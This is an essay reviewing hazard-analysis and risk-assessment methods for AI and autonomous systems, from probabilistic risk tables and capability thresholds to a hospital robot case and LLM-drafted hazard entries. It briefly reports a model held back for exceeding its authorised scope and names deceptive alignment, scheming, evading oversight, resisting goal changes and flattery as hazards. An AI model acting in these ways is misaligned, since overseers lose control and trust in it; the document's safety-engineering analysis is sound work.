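Once an assessor has a hazard, the next job is to trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues briefly mention biased medical diagnosis as a harm that can spread through society. Suppose that many clinics use the same general-purpose model to suggest which patients to see first. The pathway has six elements:

1. **Source aspect.** The model's inductive reasoning, a capability.
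2. **Hazard near the source.** The model underrates the symptoms of patients who appear rarely in its training data.
3. **Intermediate step.** Staff follow the suggested order, and some urgent cases wait too long.
4. **Propagation.** Every clinic makes the same mistake about the same patients ("correlation"), and staff come to depend on the model ("entrainment").
5. **Hazard near the harm.** Clinics miss serious illness across the whole group.
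6. **Terminal aspect.** The patients' health.

The assessor can also work backwards from the last element, much as in a fault tree. Starting from a missed illness, the assessor might think of a cause unrelated to reasoning, such as a booking system that cuts off long descriptions.

Severity has six levels. In terms of deaths, they begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million, and there are matching scales for money, jobs, the environment and so on. Likelihood has nine levels, most of them covering a factor of ten. To estimate the likelihood, the assessor breaks the pathway into steps and multiplies:

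$$P = P(\text{bias}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{bias}) \times P(\text{deaths} \mid \text{unnoticed})$$

For illustration, the chance that the model has the bias might be 30%, and the chance that nobody notices for a year might be 20%. The last factor depends on how many deaths the assessor is considering. A standard table then converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

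| Outcome within a year | Last factor | Total probability | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 death | 50% | 3% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| At least 20 deaths | 10% | 0.6% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| At least 700 deaths | 1% | 0.06% | 5 | 3 | 4 |

All three outcomes get the same risk level because, in this part of the table, one step up in severity offsets a tenfold drop in likelihood. But each step up in severity raises the minimum number of deaths more than tenfold. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its minimum number of deaths gives 0.03, 0.12 and 0.42, so by that measure the last outcome is 14 times as bad as the first.

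The risk levels are also sensitive to guesses. If the chance that nobody notices is 40% instead of 20%, the probability of the middle outcome rises to 1.2% and its risk level rises to 5. Few people could estimate such a chance to within a factor of two, so a difference of one level between two models probably means little.

The workbook's report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects. This prevents a severe risk from being averaged out, but it also hides the combined risk of several scenarios. Ten independent scenarios like the one with 20 deaths would give about a 6% chance that at least one happens. That would be level 5 if the assessor treated them as a single scenario, but the report card would show level 4 if they were rated separately. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so an attentive reader could notice that the combined risk is higher.

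The published scales also contain mistakes. The second-lowest likelihood level stops at one in 100 million and the lowest begins at one in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion event has no level. This gap matters because, at the worst severity, the second-lowest level gives a risk level of 6 and the lowest gives 0. On the scale for jobs, the fourth severity level starts at 12 million people out of work and the fifth, which is supposed to be worse, starts at 15,000. These mistakes are easy to correct, but somebody using the tables on a real model would probably have noticed them.

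Wisakanto and colleagues report no such use. Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the method in several rounds. They liked the way it breaks up complicated scenarios and makes assessors write down their assumptions, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. The workbook was still an alpha version in early user testing, and PRA for AI listed a detailed case study of a foundation model as upcoming. In a comparison with other ways of assessing AI risk, Wisakanto and colleagues rate probabilistic risk assessment "high" on seven of nine criteria and "low" on enforcing objectivity. The team was rating its own method, so the high ratings may not be objective either.

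They defend the method mainly for its breadth, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems reasonable for a model with thousands of uses, as long as nobody treats the resulting numbers as measurements.

### Capability thresholds

The large AI developers mostly take the narrower and deeper approach. They pick a few capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe in advance how much ability would be dangerous. They then test each new model and, if it reaches a threshold, add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels.

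In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). About seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High", one level below, for the first time. The "Critical" classification did not stop Astra's release, which began two days after the announcement, but it limited who could use the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has full access.

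Reuters describes a later decision with a different cause in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It reports that OpenAI gave up a planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This problem concerns what the model tends to do with its abilities, so a developer could miss it even after measuring those abilities perfectly.

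Wisakanto and colleagues criticize developers for using a few coarse thresholds, concentrating on abilities that a model can already demonstrate, paying little attention to how capabilities combine, and usually doing the evaluation themselves. The criticism of coarseness also applies somewhat to their own likelihood levels, each of which spans a factor of ten. Their better point is that the reasoning from a capability to a harm is often very short. A test may show that a model can find flaws in software, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, which systems they attack and how quickly somebody repairs the flaws.

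In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare capability levels with safety integrity levels such as the car industry's ASIL ratings. Integrity levels usually follow an industry standard, while capability levels trigger safeguards under a developer's voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues think common standards for capability levels would be useful, though they acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels too.

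### Propensities in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter deals with systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect society on a large scale. The chapter lists three main kinds of source for these risks:

- **Capabilities**, such as attacking computer systems or evading human oversight.
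- **Propensities**, such as a tendency to make things up or to resist changes to its goals.
- **Affordances**, such as access to tools, the way the developer releases the model and the number of people who use it.

GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed instructions would fit naturally under propensities, a category that Wisakanto and colleagues do not have. An assessor using their taxonomy could put it under "persistence of intent", which they class as a capability, or under "misalignment", one of the mechanisms by which a risk spreads. Either placement would be acceptable, but two assessors could easily choose different ones or overlook both. The Code, in turn, has no separate category for domain knowledge and treats knowledge of weapons as part of a capability.

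Developers who sign the Code must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. A method such as aspect-oriented hazard analysis could help with this search, as Wisakanto and colleagues suggested for an earlier draft of the Code.

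### The criticism from safety engineers

Developers and governments have taken up safety cases for frontier AI since 2024. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, the source of much of the guidance on autonomous systems, examined the research on these safety cases. They think it uses the name and prestige of safety cases from older industries but leaves out much of the method.

Hazard identification is one of the weak points. Feakins and colleagues observe that the research focuses on what models are capable of, and therefore on novel dangers such as weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour. The research is also inconsistent about what counts as a hazard. One influential paper covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while others have a broader scope or deal mainly with superintelligent models that scheme against their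 developers.

Their example is a goal that the developers specified wrongly, which safety researchers already recognise as a hazard. If only catastrophes count, it is unclear whether such a goal becomes a hazard when the damage reaches a billion dollars, when someone can foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the model is also scheming. Analysts normally rate severity after they have identified a hazard. Including severity in the definition excludes smaller cases before anyone assesses them. For instance, a model that flatters its users could do psychological harm to many people without meeting the threshold.

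The other main criticism concerns timing. According to Feakins and colleagues, many of these safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. For a language model, the equivalent decisions would include what developers leave out of the training data, how they train the model to behave, and what they monitor after release.

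Feakins and colleagues sketch how this could work for weapons knowledge. The hazard begins with the training data, which is too large for anyone to remove every relevant document. The developers can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. Somebody has to explicitly accept that risk and any side effects of the training, such as more flattery. These decisions would go in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the measures against it.

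The proposal does less to broaden the list of hazards. The paper's worked safety case covers two, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developers' aims), and both come from the literature it criticises. The safety case's top-level goal is also to avoid a "catastrophic impact". Two examples are enough to show the structure of an argument, but Feakins and colleagues don't show how to find other hazards.

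They also point out that the severity of human extinction might seem infinite, in which case no probability of a model causing it would be low enough. They suggest the "reasonably practicable" standard from UK law, which lets a developer stop when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid infinite severity by ending their scale at 500 million deaths, but this puts extinction in the same category as a disaster that most people would survive.

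### Why developers keep the list short

Developers have sensible reasons for focusing on a few capabilities. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it tracks a capability most closely if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too permanent to correct afterwards. Biased medical advice fits these criteria poorly because it was a known problem before language models existed, and doctors and regulators can correct it when they find it, whereas nobody can correct a released pathogen in the same way.

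Testing is also expensive. To find out whether a model helps people with a dangerous task, researchers may have to compare volunteers who use it with volunteers who don't. A developer that ran such tests for all 61 of Wisakanto and colleagues' aspects would probably run most of them badly. It is also easier for outsiders to check that a developer has covered a short list than that it has kept a promise to consider every possible hazard.

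Measurability is the weakest of OpenAI's criteria as a guide to hazards. It makes sense for a threshold, since a developer has to be able to tell when a model has reached it. But it can exclude a danger from the list because nobody has a good test for it yet. For example, the slow effects of millions of people relying on one model are hard to measure and potentially severe. A developer could keep the short list for thresholds and use a broader analysis to decide what belongs on it.

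### Abilities discovered after training

Even a broad analysis of a general-purpose AI model may have to rely on an incomplete list of capabilities, a problem that hardly arises with a truck or a lane keeping system. The Braunschweig engineers wrote down the skills their truck needed and then built them, whereas developers of a general-purpose model train it first and discover much of what it can do afterwards. Customers may also change its abilities by connecting new tools, training it further or finding better ways to prompt it.

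Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can't show as easily that it lacks one. As Wisakanto and colleagues put it, tests establish only a lower bound, and testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. Suppose that testers try 1,000 times to make a model do something dangerous and fail every time. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the highest value reasonably consistent with this result (at 95% confidence) satisfies

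$$(1 - p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.3%. If people make a million similar attempts after release, up to 3,000 could succeed. And this calculation assumes that the later attempts resemble the tests. Someone who discovers a cleverer approach may succeed much more often.

Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless allow assessors to give a pathway a low likelihood if there is evidence that the model lacks a necessary ability. This is hard to avoid, because otherwise every imaginable catastrophe would stay on the list for every model. A low rating is most convincing when the model falls far short, for example when it can't do the easiest version of a task even with generous help. It is less convincing when the model narrowly fails a current test, since a customer's better tools might be enough for it to succeed.

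Bottleneck analysis offers some protection, because the assessor considers an ability at its highest plausible level rather than its measured level. The workbook describes nine levels for each capability. The lower levels are fairly concrete abilities, such as predicting the direct consequences of the model's own outputs. But level 8 for "world model richness" involves "alternate planes of existence", and it is hard to see how anyone would test for that. The assessor still has to judge which levels are plausible, and has the least evidence about new abilities.

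Some measures work without a complete list of dangerous capabilities. Removing dangerous material from the training data can weaken abilities that nobody has thought to test, and limiting a model's internet access restricts both known and unknown abilities. STPA, which researchers have also tried on frontier AI, has a similar advantage because it starts from control: an engineer can require a working way to shut an agent down before knowing everything the agent might do. But a sufficiently capable model might get around a safeguard, so the safeguard's strength partly depends on the same unknown abilities.

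PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* lists a sudden jump in capabilities as one event that could start a chain of harm, along with hostile use and further training that changes a model's behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend that a developer decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major update, a newly discovered exploit or a rise in the model's ability to deceive, and put a named person in charge of starting it. That person can respond to a new ability only after somebody has noticed it, and a customer or an attacker may notice it before the developer does.

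## What a general method would have to contain

Engineers have analysed a road-works truck by its skills, a robot waiter by its surroundings, a delivery robot by its decisions and an AI agent by the actions its tools allow. Each method covers something the others leave out. A general method would have to combine their strengths and still suit quite different systems. The ten requirements below follow from gaps in the published methods, and no single source lists them all.

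### Ten requirements

1. **A capability vocabulary, with a rule for how finely to divide.** "Deliver medicine" is too coarse to analyse, and "compare two pixels" is too fine. Engineers could keep dividing a capability while its parts can go wrong in ways that harm people differently, and stop before they have to name a device. Jatzkowski and colleagues put sensor data and control of the actuators at the bottom of their graphs, where division ends.
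2. **Dependencies between capabilities.** A robot that loses track of its position can't avoid a staircase it knows only from a map. The diagram also has to distinguish inputs that a capability always needs from alternatives.
3. **Prompts that fit any capability.** Seven would cover most of the published lists: omitted, unneeded, early, late, wrong amount, wrong target and intermittent. Bias shows up only across many outputs, so analysts would have to apply the prompts to a series of outputs as well as to single ones.
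4. **An environment model.** It must include things that have no part in the task. It also has to cover what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions, which Hawkins and colleagues treat as a separate half of the safety argument.
5. **Allocation between people and machines.** For each capability, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and whether that person has enough time to act.
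6. **A search for missing and unintended capabilities.** A survey of the surroundings can reveal what the system needs but lacks. To find what it can do but shouldn't, engineers have to examine its strength, permissions and access.
7. **A link down to technology.** Specialists need a place to record why a deviation might happen. This may be a series of errors instead of one. *The missing link* (2021), for example, traces a dangerous left turn to misperceptions over several frames that lead a car to conclude that nothing is coming. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends HAZOP for systems such as an underwater vehicle that uses a learned model to find its dock.
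8. **A rating of severity and likelihood.** Bagschik and colleagues note that under ISO 26262 engineers must ignore planned safety mechanisms when they rate a hazard. A general method needs the same rule, or a planned safeguard could make a hazard look too minor to justify the safeguard.
9. **A stopping rule.** The team has to know when it has done enough.
10. **Re-analysis after a change.** The method should identify which entries a change affects, so that engineers neither start again nor trust results that no longer apply.

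### Existing methods against the requirements

The table compares STPA with seven of the methods that start from capabilities, surroundings or decisions. "Graph" is the Braunschweig capability graph, and "Perception" is Molloy and McDermid's version of HAZOP. "Shared control" is Monkhouse's method for partly automated cars, ARC is the Singaporean framework for AI agents, and "Aspects" is Wisakanto and colleagues' method for general-purpose models. The ratings are judgements rather than test results. "Yes" means the published procedure has a step for the requirement, and "No" means it leaves the matter to the analyst.

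| Requirement | STPA | Graph | ESHA | SACE | Perception | Shared control | ARC | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and division rule | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dependencies | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Prompts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Environment model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
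| People and machines | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Missing and unintended capabilities | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Link to technology | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Severity and likelihood | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
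| Re-analysis | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

STPA's supporters would probably dispute both of its "No" ratings. An experienced analyst may well notice an unintended ability, but none of the four steps prompts anyone to look for one. Leaving out likelihood is partly a strength, since probabilities for software are often guesses, but a hospital with a limited budget still has to decide which hazard to deal with first.

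The "Partly" for re-analysis with STPA is also debatable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) predicts that engineers can reuse many elements of a first analysis in later ones. This prediction is plausible, but it accompanies a recommendation to run a pilot study.

Jatzkowski and colleagues come closest to solving the re-analysis problem. Engineers who regenerate the capability graphs after a change need to verify only the knowledge used to generate them, but people still have to reassess the hazards, so the capability graph gets "Partly". SACE gets the same rating because engineers repeat its stages during design, but the guidance covers only work done before the system goes into use.

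ARC's "Yes" for a stopping rule is the least impressive in the table, because it only means that the analysis ends once every known risk on the register's fixed list has been covered. Methods that look for new hazards have no such list to finish.

ESHA is good at finding missing capabilities, while assessors using the aspects in Wisakanto and colleagues' method look for unintended ones, so each method covers half of the search for capabilities. No method fully meets the requirement for this search, for a division rule or for re-analysis. Of the ten requirements, the capability graph and SACE each at least partly meet nine, and STPA eight. Engineers could therefore reasonably extend one of these three methods instead of inventing a new one. STPA, for example, would need a capability list, a survey of the surroundings and a rating.

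### A hospital robot built twice

Comparing two versions of a hypothetical hospital robot can test how much of an analysis still applies when the technology changes. The robot hands cups of tablets to patients in bed. The first version has a camera and a learned model that recognises patients, tablets and hands. The second has fixed rules and a tag reader that detects tags on the cups and on patients' wristbands. This version holds the cup out at a fixed point beside the bed and lets go when the right wristband comes close.

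| Capability and deviation | Camera and learned model | Tag reader and fixed rules | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the patient: wrong target | It confuses two patients who look alike | It reads the wristband of the patient in the next bed | Same hazard, new cause |
| Identify the tablets: wrong target | It confuses two similar tablets | Someone has put the wrong tag on the cup | Same hazard, new cause |
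| Notice other people: omitted | A child is below the camera's view | Nobody without a tag is noticeable to the robot | Same hazard, much more likely |
| Release the cup: early | It takes a hand near the cup for a hand holding it | The wristband is close, but the patient hasn't gripped the cup | Same hazard, new cause |
| Release the cup: late | A blanket hides the patient's fingers | The patient reaches with the arm that has no wristband | Same hazard, new cause |
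| Locate the patient's hand: wrong target | The arm pushes the cup into the patient's chest | The robot no longer locates hands | Entry disappears |
| Hold the cup at a fixed point: wrong amount | Not used | The cup is too far away, and the patient leans out of bed and falls | New entry |
| None | None | The reader's radio signal disturbs an infusion pump | New hazard |

Five of the six original entries keep their wording, which is a good result for the capability approach. A team that had analysed the first version would have a useful start on the second. But all the causes and some of the ratings change.

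The change matters most for people without tags. Suppose the robot makes 200 handovers a day and a visitor is within reach of its arm during 5% of them. If the camera version misses one visitor in a thousand, it misses one about every 100 days. The tag version misses all ten each day. Most of these visitors would come to no harm, but engineers could no longer treat the hazard as rare.

The patient who leans out of bed is a more serious problem for the claim that capability analyses carry over. The engineers removed the robot's ability to find a hand when they chose the tag reader, so the patient now has to reach. A team that checked only the old entries would miss this hazard, but it could find it by going through the list of who does what and noticing that one capability had passed from the robot to the patient.

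None of the seven prompts leads to the interference with the infusion pump, because the robot's reader is working as intended and sending radio signals isn't one of the robot's useful capabilities. Engineers need a separate check of the physical effects of each new part, such as heat, radiation and moving edges. Conventional safety engineering already covers these effects well, so a general method could borrow that check.

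### 1,680 entries before any combination

A full table for even a modest robot would be long. With 12 capabilities, 7 prompts and 20 elements of the environment, there are

$$12 \times 7 \times 20 = 1{,}680$$

entries. At five minutes each, a team would need 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Many companies could afford that.

They could not afford to examine every combination. The 20 elements form 190 pairs, which raises the total to 15,960. If two capabilities can also go wrong at once, there are 66 pairs of capabilities and 49 pairs of prompts for each. Even with only one element of the environment at a time, this gives

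$$66 \times 49 \times 20 = 64{,}680$$

entries, which would keep the team busy for more than two and a half years.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one important combination, a robot that carries hot soup while a child plays nearby. If the child runs in front of it, the robot has to stop, but a sudden stop can spill the soup and scald the child. An analyst who considered the child and the soup separately could easily miss this. The proposed requirement limits how hard the robot brakes when it carries something hot, although this would lengthen its stopping distance.

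### Pruning and simulation

The simplest way to shorten the list is to remove impossible entries. The database for the Braunschweig truck kept about 7% of its combinations, and the same share of 1,680 would be only 115. A hospital robot probably has fewer impossible combinations, because the truck's total included thousands of events at a speed it never reaches without a driver.

Engineers can use dependencies to prune combinations of failures more safely. Two deviations deserve a joint entry if their capabilities share an input, or if one capability is supposed to detect the other's errors. If each of the 12 capabilities has such a link with three others, there are 18 pairs instead of 66, and 17,640 entries instead of 64,680. This is still too many to discuss one by one, so the team would have to start with those that could kill someone. But this method keeps linked failures, which the team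 would miss if it considered only single failures.

Simulation allows engineers to examine far more scenarios than a team could discuss, and to repeat the analysis quickly when the design changes. Mbaye and colleagues recommend it for new aircraft for these reasons, but they warn that simulations take a lot of effort to set up and validate, and still reflect the analyst's assumptions. For example, a simulation that doesn't model patients leaning will not show them falling out of bed.

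The simulator also needs checking, because its makers may not have designed it for safety-critical work. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make this point in their safety case templates for autonomous systems, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

Incident reports can reveal some hazards that analysts didn't think of. Mbaye and colleagues describe MIKA, software that searches large collections of accident and incident reports for hazards relevant to a new design. A hospital could search its own records in a similar way for patients who fell while reaching for something. But reporting to some databases is voluntary, so an absence of reports doesn't show that a hazard is rare.

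### Drafting entries with language models

A language model can draft thousands of entries in the time a team needs for a few. Two 2023 papers tested ChatGPT on hazard analysis. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, ChatGPT gave yes-or-no answers about possible hazards, and its explanations were more useful than the answers alone, even when it was wrong. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* found ChatGPT inadequate for STPA without experts, but suggested that experts working closely with it might do better than experts alone.

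*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2025 study of four leading models in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios they wrote were valid. Another study from 2025 found that models were adequate at imagining hazards but struggled to rate risks numerically.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on ratings. The team collected 3,000 entries from real hazard analyses in the car industry, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and set aside 1,000 of them to test nine language models. Each model had to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk, and rate severity, exposure and controllability.

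The models identified who was at risk almost perfectly but did poorly on the ratings. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the resulting integrity level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple fixed rules scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a car travelling at 40 km/h was already slowing down for someone crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts considered this easy for a driver to control and assigned ASIL B, but a model rated it as very hard to control, which raised the level to ASIL D.

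Underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly classified 41% of ASIL A, B and C cases as needing only ordinary quality management, up from 14.9%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible descriptions of hazards. This may be generous, because the best score for matching the experts' account of how the event unfolds was only 0.2 out of 1. But the experts' account may contain details the models didn't have. In one published example, the model loses credit for omitting that the road goes downhill, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark covers only one malfunction. For now, its results give engineers good reason to do the ratings themselves.

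Ordinary software can at least stop a model from skipping entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The same design would suit a grid of capabilities and prompts. However, the model also writes the list of controllers, so if it omits one, the tool creates no entries for that controller.

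*ARGOS* addresses combinations of risk factors. Its software looks up physical properties in a set of rules written by experts, for example that children move unpredictably, and prompts a language model to describe how up to three factors could interact. Chen and colleagues used it to expand 48 starting scenarios into 365. They report better results than with other ways of prompting a language model, but they did not compare it with a team of engineers, so their comparison doesn't show whether the software would find hazards that a competent team would miss.

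People may also search less well when they start from a model's draft. Siddique argues that they tend to check the listed hazards instead of looking for others, and doubt their own ideas if the model didn't have them. In his illustration, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, but when the engineer reviews a model's draft instead, the final list contains only 68%. If three engineers and the model work separately and then combine their lists, the combined list contains 88%.

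Siddique chose plausible inputs for these figures rather than measuring them. The comparison is also unfair because one side has three engineers and the other has one. With a single engineer, his formula for separate work gives 84%, which is less than the engineer finds alone and therefore impossible for a combined list. The practical advice, that engineers write their own list first and then ask the model what is missing, is still sensible and takes little effort to follow.

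### Arguing that the list is complete enough

No team can prove that it has found every hazard, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask the team to show that it has used all reasonable means to find hazards. Their template breaks the argument into six claims. The table applies these to the hospital robot, with invented examples of evidence and doubts.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
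| The criteria for judging risk are adequate | A table of severity and likelihood that the hospital has approved | It treats frail patients and healthy staff alike |
| The process is appropriate | Reasons for choosing the prompts and the simulator | The simulator contains no visitors |
| The analysts are suitably qualified and experienced | A team that includes a nurse and a machine-learning specialist | Nobody on it knows tag readers |
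| The analysis covers all relevant scenarios | A survey of the ward and a search of incident reports | The survey took place outside visiting hours |
| It covers all credible causes | A list of causes for each deviation | The list dates from the camera version |
| It covers all potential controls | A list of controls, with notes on which are practicable | The list has nothing to stop patients from leaning out of bed |

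Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts "defeaters". The team has to answer each one with evidence or weaken the claim until the doubt no longer applies. For example, it could survey the ward again during visiting hours or allow the robot to work only when there are no visitors. This is more honest than stating that the team followed a recognised method.

They also suggest assessing completeness in two parts. The team would first show that the description of the operational design domain is valid and complete, and then that the analysis covers the hazards within that domain. This lets different people check each part. A nurse can say whether the description of the ward leaves anything out without knowing hazard analysis.

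The argument still depends on the people who make it. As Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who doubts the reviewers also has reason to doubt the reviewers' list of defeaters. A second team that works independently would help, and would also allow a rough estimate of what both teams have missed. Suppose that one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it finds about half of all hazards, the total is

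$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

The combined list contains 50, which leaves about 10 that neither team found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. If both teams start from the same capability list or the same language model, they will tend to miss the same hazards, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate could still be part of a stopping rule. A company might keep looking for hazards until the estimated number of missed serious ones falls below one, and bring in people with different backgrounds if the teams' lists are suspiciously similar.

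### An experiment to test a general method

A convincing experiment would compare a general method with STPA and HAZOP in several industries. The three systems analyzed could be a hospital robot, a driverless yard truck and an AI agent that pays invoices. Four teams of three people would apply each method to each system, which makes 36 teams. Researchers would assign people to methods at random, train them equally and give each team 40 hours. The analysis would take 4,320 person-hours, or a little over two years' work for one person.

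Researchers should judge the teams by hazards later seen in operation, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare their findings with. But if the teams work on a new system, the developer has to remove any serious hazard they find, so their best findings may never appear in the operating records.

To avoid this, researchers could choose systems that have been in use for several years and give the teams only documents from before the launch. The fertilizer plant study did this with its STPA team. The operating records should include near misses and every occasion when a safeguard worked. Otherwise, they would mostly cover hazards the original analysis missed, which would bias the comparison against whichever method the original analysts used.

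The participants must not know about the incidents. This is hardest to ensure for teams that use a language model, since its training data may include reports of the incidents. Those teams would need to analyze systems whose incident records are unpublished.

Two judges who don't know which method a team used would decide whether its list covers each hazard in the records. The judges would need detailed matching rules in advance. Tetteh and colleagues first compared the output of different models by matching identifiers and found total disagreement where the models had only given the same controllers different names. Their later method of comparing words still missed many matches, and comparing meanings raised the match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points.

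Four teams per method would not be enough to detect a small difference in a single industry. If the share of hazards found typically varies by 10 percentage points between teams, a difference between two methods would have to be about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. Combining the three industries reduces this to about 8 points. A smaller difference might still matter if the extra hazards were fatal, so researchers should report serious hazards separately.

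The experiment should also include a change of technology, since the main reason to start from capabilities is that the results can be reused. After the first 40 hours, each team would receive a revised design, such as the hospital robot with a tag reader instead of a camera. Researchers would measure how long the teams took to update their analyses and whether they found the new hazards, including the patient who leans out of bed.

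A general method would pass if, in every industry, the teams using it found at least as many serious hazards as the STPA and HAZOP teams, and updated their work faster without missing more of the new hazards. If it succeeded with the robot and the truck but failed with the invoice agent, it could still be useful for physical machines, though engineers would need a different method for software.
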